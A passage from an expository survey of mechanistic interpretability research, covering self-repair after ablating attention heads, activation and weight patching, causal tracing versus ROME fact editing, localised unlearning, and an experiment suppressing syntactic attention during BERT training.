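Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe dormant backups that ablation activates. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Together, the eight backup heads were already adding 0.57 logits before anyone removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so a head that helps a little at first and more as the signal weakens also counts. The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, but not against backup heads. Most of them also come from a single true-or-false task, for which components were selected because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern.

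Backup and weaker suppression can both compensate for switched-off heads in the same run. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) switched off ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name. The network recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the name less, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from normalization.

How much of the damage a model makes up for changes with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The model with 410 million parameters made up for slightly more than the full loss, but in the one with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of damage remained. The smaller model had far more suppression to release, because it had been suppressing the right name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model. The larger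 model still had backup heads. In a separate test, holding selected ones at their usual outputs increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07. Other heads may have offset the backup heads, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. All their prompts were of the Mary-and-John type, but the difference between the models is a reason not to assume that DeepMind's 70% holds for all language models.

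### The value that replaces the activation

The replacement value affects both how much damage an ablation does and which components rank as most important. To compare rankings, Li and Janson replaced each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, which changes little besides the names. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from their least damaging constant, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 with the one from zero ablation.

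Zeroing a neuron can strengthen or reverse its signal, as an example based on Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. The scale puts the true statement's value at +1, the midpoint of 5 at 0, and the false statement's value at −1, so an activation of zero is at +5. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore gives later layers a "true" signal five times as strong as the original, and zeroing it on the false statement reverses the signal. Replacing the activation with 5 would remove the distinction, while a random draw of 4 or 6 would either preserve the signal or reverse it. In practice, the average over a dataset is close to the midpoint for most pairs but not all, so even mean ablation removes more of the signal from some pairs than from others.

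A replacement can also put the network into a state that no text would produce. Even a value copied from another prompt, normal in itself, may conflict with the rest of the run, for example when one layer's output refers to the Louvre and the others still refer to the Colosseum. Training gave the later layers no reason to handle such combinations sensibly. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a last-layer head that was helping to predict the next word, the correct word's logit rose on some tokens, purely because of normalization. They had first assumed that such self-repair serves a purpose, but came to suspect that many instances are accidents of this kind. They recommend either holding the normalization fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

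But compensation depends on which components are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model. Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more damage each head's ablation does once the name movers are gone. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, and 98% with the normalization held fixed. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output, the figure dropped to 40%, which is no better than chance. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* likewise found that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

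### Interaction effects in activation patching

Patching in values from a closely matched prompt avoids some of these unnatural states, but the other components still affect the result. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the effect of overwriting a head in the original run is related to the effect of restoring it in the altered one. Write y(original, altered) for the score when the prompt is the original and the head's value comes from the altered one. Then

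effect of overwriting = y(original, original) − y(original, altered)

effect of restoring = y(altered, original) − y(altered, altered)

interaction = effect of overwriting − effect of restoring

The interaction is zero if the rest of the network just adds the head's contribution to everything else. In a real transformer, how much a head matters usually depends on what the other components are doing. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, is an extreme case. Restoring it in a prompt with unrelated names raised the right name's lead by 2.575 logits, but overwriting it in the original prompt lowered the lead by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. The head ranks first of 144 when measured by restoring and twelfth when measured by overwriting.

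Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how far the patch moves the activations and how nonlinear the later layers are, so the choice of altered prompt matters. When they only swapped the two names, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads had a correlation of 0.919. With new names and no repetition, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

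Restoring misses some heads, although it gives a seemingly cleaner measurement by leaving the interaction out. For example, some heads in this circuit detect that a name has occurred twice. If a researcher restores one of them in a prompt where no name is repeated, the heads that would use its output cannot do so, and it appears unimportant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose reporting the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A large interaction suggests that a head's importance depends on the prompt or on which other heads are working, and that testing heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism.

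The sign of the interaction is an unreliable clue to a head's role. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers and have negative interactions, as expected for heads that can replace each other. Yet three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head, with an interaction close to zero, had an effect that rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. Finding this required ablating heads in groups.

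Ablating a group of heads can also produce results that their individual scores would not predict. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the lead when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret such figures because earlier researchers had mapped this circuit by hand. They acknowledge that fully controlling for interactions requires searching through combinations of components, which is not feasible in a large model. In an unmapped network, a large interaction would show that the account was incomplete, but not what it was missing.

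### Repair without learning

Ablating layer 18 in DeepMind's model doesn't change the function that layer 20 computes. Layer 20 contributes more only because its input has changed. Rerunning the ablated model on the same prompt with the same replacement always gives exactly the same amount of compensation. Compensation by learning, as in Example A, instead builds up over training steps. Recovery after a brain lesion can involve both kinds of compensation.

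Ablating a layer in a trained model measures how much the model's answer depends on that layer when activations in the rest of the network can change in response. Later components can compensate for the missing layer, so a small total effect doesn't show that the layer was doing nothing. Freezing those components shows which ones compensate. Testing whether the model needed the layer to learn the facts requires retraining, as in ROAR.

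Networks can learn to repair themselves without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. The team that discovered the backup heads suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but DeepMind's model was trained without it and still repaired itself. *The Hydra Effect* presents this result as disproving the idea, though dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it. Testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout. The DeepMind team conjectures that gradient descent occasionally breaks components by accident, which would have an effect similar to dropout.

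Gupta and colleagues suggest that repair could arise even if it has no benefit. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls. Heads that suppress the name would be useful for correcting this overshoot in the intact model, and their weaker suppression after an ablation would be a side effect. In saved copies from different stages of training, suppression broadly grew and shrank along with the overshoot. But Gupta and colleagues only observed these copies. Testing whether the overshoot causes the suppression to develop would require changing one of the two during training and seeing whether the other followed.

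## Locating a fact and then editing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored single attention heads in altered prompts to measure what each head contributes. Researchers have used the same operation to look for where a model stores a fact, and have then tried to change the fact by editing the weights there. They measured both steps on the same facts in the same models, so their results show whether an activation's importance during a run predicts where editing the weights will work.

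### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves its activations at every layer and token.
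2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, the name is still noisy, but the researcher overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with its value from the clean run.

Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the result:

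total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one activation restored) − P(corrupted)

In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues tested over 1,000 statements in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL and found that noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

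They then restored activations in early layers while holding the later MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs, and the early activations lost their effect. Doing the same to the attention blocks did not remove the effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding its properties to the residual stream, and that later attention heads copy those properties to the end of the prompt.

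These experiments show that restoring an activation can bring back the answer on a damaged prompt. But the activation at layer 15 includes what the earlier layers added, so a large effect there shows that the information is present by layer 15, not that layer 15's weights store it.

### Writing a different fact into one layer

To test their account, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts by editing one weight matrix. The second matrix of an MLP block, W, turns a vector k of neuron activations into the block's output, Wk. They treat k as a key that identifies the subject, and Wk as a value that holds what the model knows about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, could move the Space Needle to Paris as follows:

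1. Find the key k\*. The researcher runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token.
2. Find the value v\*. Gradient descent looks for a vector that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key k\* produces the value v\*:

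Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) times

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This ratio is close to zero when k has little in common with k\*, so most other facts should survive. Gradient descent finds v\* but never updates the weights. The edit leaves all other matrices unchanged.

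Meng and colleagues tested the editing method on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one on nearly all of the edited statements and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer changed the edited statements just as reliably, but the model then preferred the correct answer on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

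Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found large effects, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But they conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can identify the layer a model happens to use for a fact, but it doesn't help in choosing which middle layer to edit.

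### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing and editing results can peak in the same layers on average even if they don't match for individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two for each fact separately, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, although ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default.

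For every fact, they edited the model at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

They also expressed the tracing effect as a fraction. If restoring some activations had raised "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462 in the example above, the fraction would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. By default, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at once and took the token with the largest effect.

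The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. If facts were easiest to change where tracing finds them, the two would rise together. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

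Tracing might predict editing success better for tasks other than replacing a fact, so they tried four others. They tested each task with four editing methods: ROME, a variant called MEMIT that spreads the change over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table uses the example prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and shows how many percentage points of variance tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer explained.

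| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gave when the name was noisy | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
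| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the name is noisy | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this gain to the noise added to the subject's name, which Fact Forcing shares with tracing and the other tasks do not. Even in this case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Tracing added almost nothing in Fact Erasure, the task closest to unlearning.

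The ROME result for Error Injection is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to explain. The paraphrase results don't have this problem. For the same task and method, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in how well edits carried over to paraphrases, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

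Hase and colleagues also replaced tracing with ablation. They set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. The size of the drop did not predict where edits would succeed either. Tracing did no better for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, which makes it unlikely that every edit succeeded merely because every layer held part of the fact. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset of questions. The finding is well supported for short factual prompts in English and for edits to whole MLP layers in these two models. Hase and colleagues caution that it may not hold for larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

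### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. They put it this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this somewhat surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. (Meng and colleagues had based their similar conjecture on a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which they read as showing that layers can change places with little harm. Hase and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues for the opposite conclusion.)

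A made-up two-layer model shows how overriding could work. The score is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". Layer A stores the Space Needle's location and adds 6 to the score. Layer B adds nothing for this subject.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | 0 | 6 | Seattle |
| Subject corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| Corrupted, A restored | 6 | 0 | 6 | Seattle |
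| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| A edited | −6 | 0 | −6 | Paris |
| B edited | 6 | −12 | −6 | Paris |

Tracing correctly assigns the whole effect to A. Editing B works just as well, provided that B's input still identifies the Space Needle, and ROME's search for v\* would find the −12. Both results can be true because the two methods test different things. Tracing measures how one particular value, the activation from the clean run, affects a damaged run. Editing requires only that some change to the layer's weights produces the desired answer, which is possible even if the layer contributed nothing to the original answer.

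An edit's success also depends on the route from the edited layer to the output, whatever information that layer normally carries. ROME changes the MLP output at the subject's last token, and a later attention head has to copy the change to the end of the prompt. ROME failed at the last layer, probably because no attention heads come after it. This limit would apply to every fact, which would help explain why the choice of layer predicts success much better than the tracing result for a particular fact.

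According to Hase and colleagues, their results are compatible with tracing being right about where information passes. But the results undermine a common way of checking such claims, in which researchers edit the component they identified and treat a successful edit as proof that it was the right one. In the two-layer model, someone who believed that B stored the fact could edit B and appear to be right.

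Editing A and editing B give the same answer to this prompt, but the resulting models differ. If B is edited, A still adds 6 in favour of Seattle, so a question that uses A without activating B's correction would get the old answer.

### Editing the lookup instead of the output

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested for leftovers of this kind. The researchers agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute the problem to this particular method of localisation. Tracing scores components by their effect on the final answer, so they expected it to give high scores to those that extract a fact and put it into the required form. They instead searched for the MLP layers that look up the fact.

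Their main dataset links 1,567 athletes to baseball, basketball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, they selected the MLP blocks that most influenced the answer through the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the selected components to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, adding loss terms to protect other facts and general language ability. The lookup, tracing and random selections all had the same number of parameters. The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

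Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions, where they beat every other selection by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. The team also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Models whose edits were guided by tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers of the models edited by tracing. The probe result is less independent than the others, because the team had also used probes to select the lookup layers.

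Updating the lookup layers worked better than updating all MLP blocks or a random selection of them, so the advantage doesn't come merely from editing MLPs. The advantage was much smaller in another task, where the team reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf and most selections performed about equally. The retraining test distinguished the methods in only one task, because every model relearned too easily in the golf task and none recovered anything on CounterFact.

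Guo and colleagues' 2025 results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used the same lookup layers for all athletes in a model, so they did not test whether the location of an individual fact predicts the success of its edit. They also mainly measured whether the old answer was still recoverable, while Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether the model gave the new one. Localisation may help with removing what produced an answer even if it doesn't help with changing the answer. The evidence that it helps with removal is good for the athletes and weaker elsewhere, and it depends on finding the lookup layers by hand.

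### Unlearning with known locations

Later tests disagree about whether localisation helps unlearning. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that update only selected parameters, and rejected the assumption that this by itself leads to effective removal. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) is more favourable to localisation. It identifies parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models, and reports that existing unlearning methods hardly change these vectors and mostly suppress them during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

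Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so comparing localisation methods with one another only shows whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by planting facts in known weights. They continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

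Boglioni and colleagues then unlearned the forget set and measured precision as the probability that a weight holding forget-set data scored higher for change than one that did not. Random changes would give 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest standard method, reached only 0.515. A method that was given the locations of the weights to edit reached 0.915, but SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well. This is strong evidence that unlearning can change answers without specifically targeting the weights that store them, much like an edit to layer B.

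The evidence that precise unlearning lasts longer is weaker. After further training on other people's details, the model leaked the fewest email addresses with the informed method, but SimNPO did just as well on the numerical fields. The two methods also have different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. The facts were planted in individual weights scattered at random across nearly all layers. Natural training may store facts quite differently, perhaps without confining them to a small set of weights.

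A location that is accurate before training can become outdated during it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and repeatedly used patching to measure which connections mattered for a task. The set of important connections changed during training, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. A researcher who locates a skill first and freezes everything else may therefore freeze the components that training would have moved it to. The changes were much larger for connections involving attention than for those involving MLP blocks, which Chen and colleagues think is why localisation has seemed to work for facts. But their estimates for attention also varied more between samples of the same data, so some of the apparent change may be noise.

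An unlearning method can target the right weights and still damage other knowledge that depends on them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. With all three methods, models whose representations overlapped less lost less of what they were supposed to keep.

### Patching weights instead of activations

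Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address the gap between where information passes and where the weights produce it. They take a base model and a version of it that further training has made better at following instructions. Both models receive the same input. The researchers copy one component's weights, such as those of a single MLP neuron, from the trained version into the base model, and measure how much of the difference between the two models this recovers:

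effect of component c = (F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

F measures how closely an activation at a chosen layer matches a direction associated with following instructions. This direction comes from comparing the trained model's activations on prompts with and without an instruction.

Suppose a model computes b·(a·x), where component A multiplies the input by a and component B multiplies the result by b. In the base model, a is 0 and b is 1. Training changes a to 1 but doesn't change b. Copying either component's activation from the trained model into the base model restores the full output, so activation patching gives them equal scores. Copying A's weight also restores the output, but copying B's weight has no effect, so copying weights correctly identifies A as the component that training changed.

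Transplanting one component at a time can also miss what training did. If training had changed both a and b from 0 to 1, copying either weight alone would leave the product at 0, and each component would score zero even though the capability depends on both. Sun and colleagues can transplant groups of components, but their search for sources scores each component separately.

They report that the sources of instruction following lie mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers collect and pass on the signal. They also used the scores to decide how to combine several specialised models, which gave the best average performance of the methods they compared. This result, like a successful edit, is encouraging but indirect evidence for the locations. Their preprint is about instruction following and does not test whether weight patching finds better places to edit facts.

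Sun and colleagues limit their claim to the difference between the two models they compare. The method can identify weights that carry the capability after one training run, but another run might have put it in different weights.

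## Suppressing syntactic attention while BERT is trained

Sun and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not test whether a capability would still develop if training could not use the same components. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They penalised BERT, an early language model from Google, for forming attention heads that follow grammatical relations, and measured how much grammar it learned. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Their version has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

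### Heads that follow grammar

In one common way of describing a sentence, each word modifies another word, called its parent. In "builds ugly nests", the adjective "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Syntactic attention structure is the tendency of particular heads to attend to words in particular relations, so that one head might link adjectives to nouns and another objects to verbs.

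*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported such heads in the finished model. The study took the word that received most of a head's attention as that head's prediction and checked the predictions against annotated newspaper text. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Another head reached 94.3% for determiners such as "the", compared with 51.7% for the rule. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head was barely more accurate than the rule, and no single head did well across all relations. A small classifier that combined the attention of all the heads with information about the words identified the correct syntactic parent 77% of the time.

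Strong attention to a word does not show that the model's output depends on it. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to a token that separates pieces of text. Clark and colleagues calculated that changing this attention would hardly affect the predictions. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed attention heads from a translation model. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 heads that process the source sentence by an adjustable gate, then trained the model further with a penalty on open gates. On one English-Russian dataset, closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by only 0.15 points. The last heads removed were those that followed grammatical relations or attended to adjacent words.

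Voita and colleagues pruned heads from a trained translation model while the part containing the heads kept learning. They froze the part that writes the translation so that it could not take over the missing heads' functions. This falls somewhere between ablation and retraining, although Chen and colleagues count it as an experiment on a finished model. In preliminary tests, pruning a trained model gave slightly better translations than training one with few heads from the start. The spare heads may have helped during training, but the pruned model had also trained for longer.

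### Doubts about evidence from finished models

Chen and colleagues argue that the heads Clark and colleagues found could be a side effect of training that doesn't affect the model's abilities. Evolutionary biologists call traits that arise as side effects spandrels, and the human chin may be an example.

Damage from an ablation can also be misleading. Suppose a head adds 3 to some score and a component that developed later subtracts 3. Ablating only the head leaves the −3 in place, so the head looks important even though the model would do just as well without either. Chen and colleagues suggest that a structure could become vestigial in this way, like the human tailbone, yet be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does harm. Ablating the finished model also can't show whether it needed its syntactic attention heads to learn grammar.

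Other networks also show evidence of vestigial structures. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive (2023) studied neurons that respond mainly to one category in networks trained to classify. These neurons appear within the first few passes through the data, then recede without disappearing. Ablating them early in training damaged the network. Penalising their selectivity early also interfered with training, but penalising it later had little effect on final accuracy. The neurons therefore behave somewhat like the temporary aid in Example B.

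### The penalty and its results

Chen and colleagues added a term to BERT's ordinary loss, L_MLM:

L = L_MLM + λ · (sum of γ(i, j) over all pairs in which word j modifies word i)

γ(i, j) = (largest attention weight from i to j) + (largest attention weight from j to i)

Each maximum covers all heads in all layers. If one head gives a noun's adjective a weight of 0.8 and no other head gives it more than 0.3, only the 0.8 counts. Once training has pushed that weight below 0.3, another head's weight becomes the largest and training pushes that one down instead. The model therefore can't avoid the penalty by moving the function to a different head. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations.

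In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained BERT under four conditions, with three seeds each. They trained it normally, suppressed syntactic attention throughout, promoted it throughout, or suppressed it with λ = 0.001 for the first 3,000 steps and then set λ to 0.

They measured grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right when it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The GLUE score is an average over language-understanding tasks, for which they fine-tuned each model. The loss in the table doesn't include the penalty.

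| Structure during training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

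In normal training, the structure forms abruptly while the loss is falling steeply, and BLiMP scores start to climb soon afterwards. Models with the structure suppressed throughout training show no clear sudden drop in loss or jump in BLiMP scores. Promoting the structure lowers the loss early on, but those models end up with by far the highest loss and, at 100,000 steps, are no better at grammar than normally trained models.

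### How long the suppression lasts

After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than in normal training. The loss improved only slightly, and Chen and colleagues had picked 3,000 steps because, of the durations they tried, it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps the advantage had disappeared. Brief suppression seems to have sped up learning without producing a better final model.

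With longer suppression, the jump in syntactic attention came later and was smaller, until there was no clear jump. Models whose suppression ended later also had less time to recover before step 100,000, but the overall pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues tested every model 50,000 steps after its suppression ended.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a competing strategy. When syntactic attention is suppressed, the loss has an early, sharp drop at around 6,000 steps. The model also gets better at predicting words from long stretches of context, and its attention depends less on how close a word is. They infer that the model is learning to use the general content of a passage instead of local grammar, and that a model that has made this change cannot then develop the usual syntactic attention. The evidence that the two strategies compete is stronger than the evidence about what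 the other strategy is, which rests partly on attention patterns.

Models released during the early drop turned out worst, and releasing models after the drop did less damage. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the objective in the middle of an abrupt transition is especially harmful. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also rises over the first 10,000 steps, so models released at different times resumed normal training under somewhat different conditions.

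A critical period is a stretch of training during which a network must learn something or never learn it. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they found one. They suggest in their introduction that the early transition ends a critical period, but in an appendix they reject the term because the suppressed structure forms as soon as the penalty allows it. That is true after brief suppression, but after long suppression the structure did not form in the training they ran. This is what we would expect if there were a critical period, though much longer runs might still have produced the structure.

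### Whether the structure is necessary for learning grammar

Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs the structure to develop grammatical abilities. The promoted models are good evidence against the alternative explanation that the penalty made BERT worse at everything, grammar included. Their loss was much higher than that of the suppressed models, yet their BLiMP score matched the normal model's at 100,000 steps, so even a lot of general damage doesn't have to reduce the grammar score.

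Side effects on attention are harder to rule out. The penalty applies to all attention between grammatically related words, whatever its purpose, and these words are often next to each other. It therefore also weakens heads that simply attend to adjacent words, which were among the most important in Voita and colleagues' translation model. In the suppressed BERT, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Losing information about word order could itself make the model worse at grammar, and the interventionist account of causation excludes manipulations that affect the outcome other than through the proposed cause. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would be a useful control.

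Chen and colleagues accept that the cause may be something closely associated with the structure. They point out that grammar still improved sharply after the structure formed when they changed the timing of the structure. This strengthens the connection, but the order alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and found that the structure appears sharply once the dataset is large enough. They also showed, in a simplified mathematical model of attention, that heads can learn strong patterns first and weaker ones only with more data. In ordinary training the model sees more text with every step, so grammar might come after the structure because it takes more text to learn. The penalty experiment is better evidence than the order, because the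 suppressed models learned less grammar in the same number of steps.

The suppressed models still learned some grammar. At 100,000 steps they scored 0.17 above chance, about 70% of the normal models' 0.24. At 300,000 steps they scored about half as far above chance as the normal models, though this figure is rough because each score has a standard error of 0.05. Chen and colleagues write that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BERT learns less grammar in a given amount of training when it cannot attend normally to grammatical neighbours, but calling that attention necessary for grammar as a whole is too strong.

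Chen and colleagues also examined 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained from different seeds. How closely a model's attention followed grammar did not correlate with its loss or its BLiMP score. This could still fit their conclusion if grammatical ability requires only a certain minimum of this attention structure and all 25 models had reached it. Chen and colleagues suspect such a threshold because grammatical ability in the promoted models improved sharply before the structure had finished growing. The lack of correlation does undermine any attempt to judge a model's grammatical ability by how closely its attention heads follow a parse.

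The penalty always applied from the first step, so the results don't show whether BERT needs the structure only early in training or keeps using it. Penalising the structure only after BERT had learned grammar, as Ranadive did with class-selective neurons, would help to show which.

### Later tests on other models

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested whether a fully trained model uses such heads. They took four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. After "The flower by the bed is", "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed", and measured the model's preference on a scale from 0 (it treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject). The average over 46 sentences fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

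Timkey and Linzen also compared the four subject-verb heads with random sets of four other heads, switching each set's attention between the right noun and the wrong one. On the preference scale, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of simulations, so the subject-verb heads did not clearly stand out. On a measure that covers all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of simulations, just within the 5% limit that Timkey and Linzen had set. Other parts of the network may carry the same information. Or, as they suggest, citing Chen and colleagues, the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. They could not check this because no checkpoints from GPT-2's training are public. Even if they are right about GPT-2, their result and the one for BERT don't together show that BERT's heads are vestigial.

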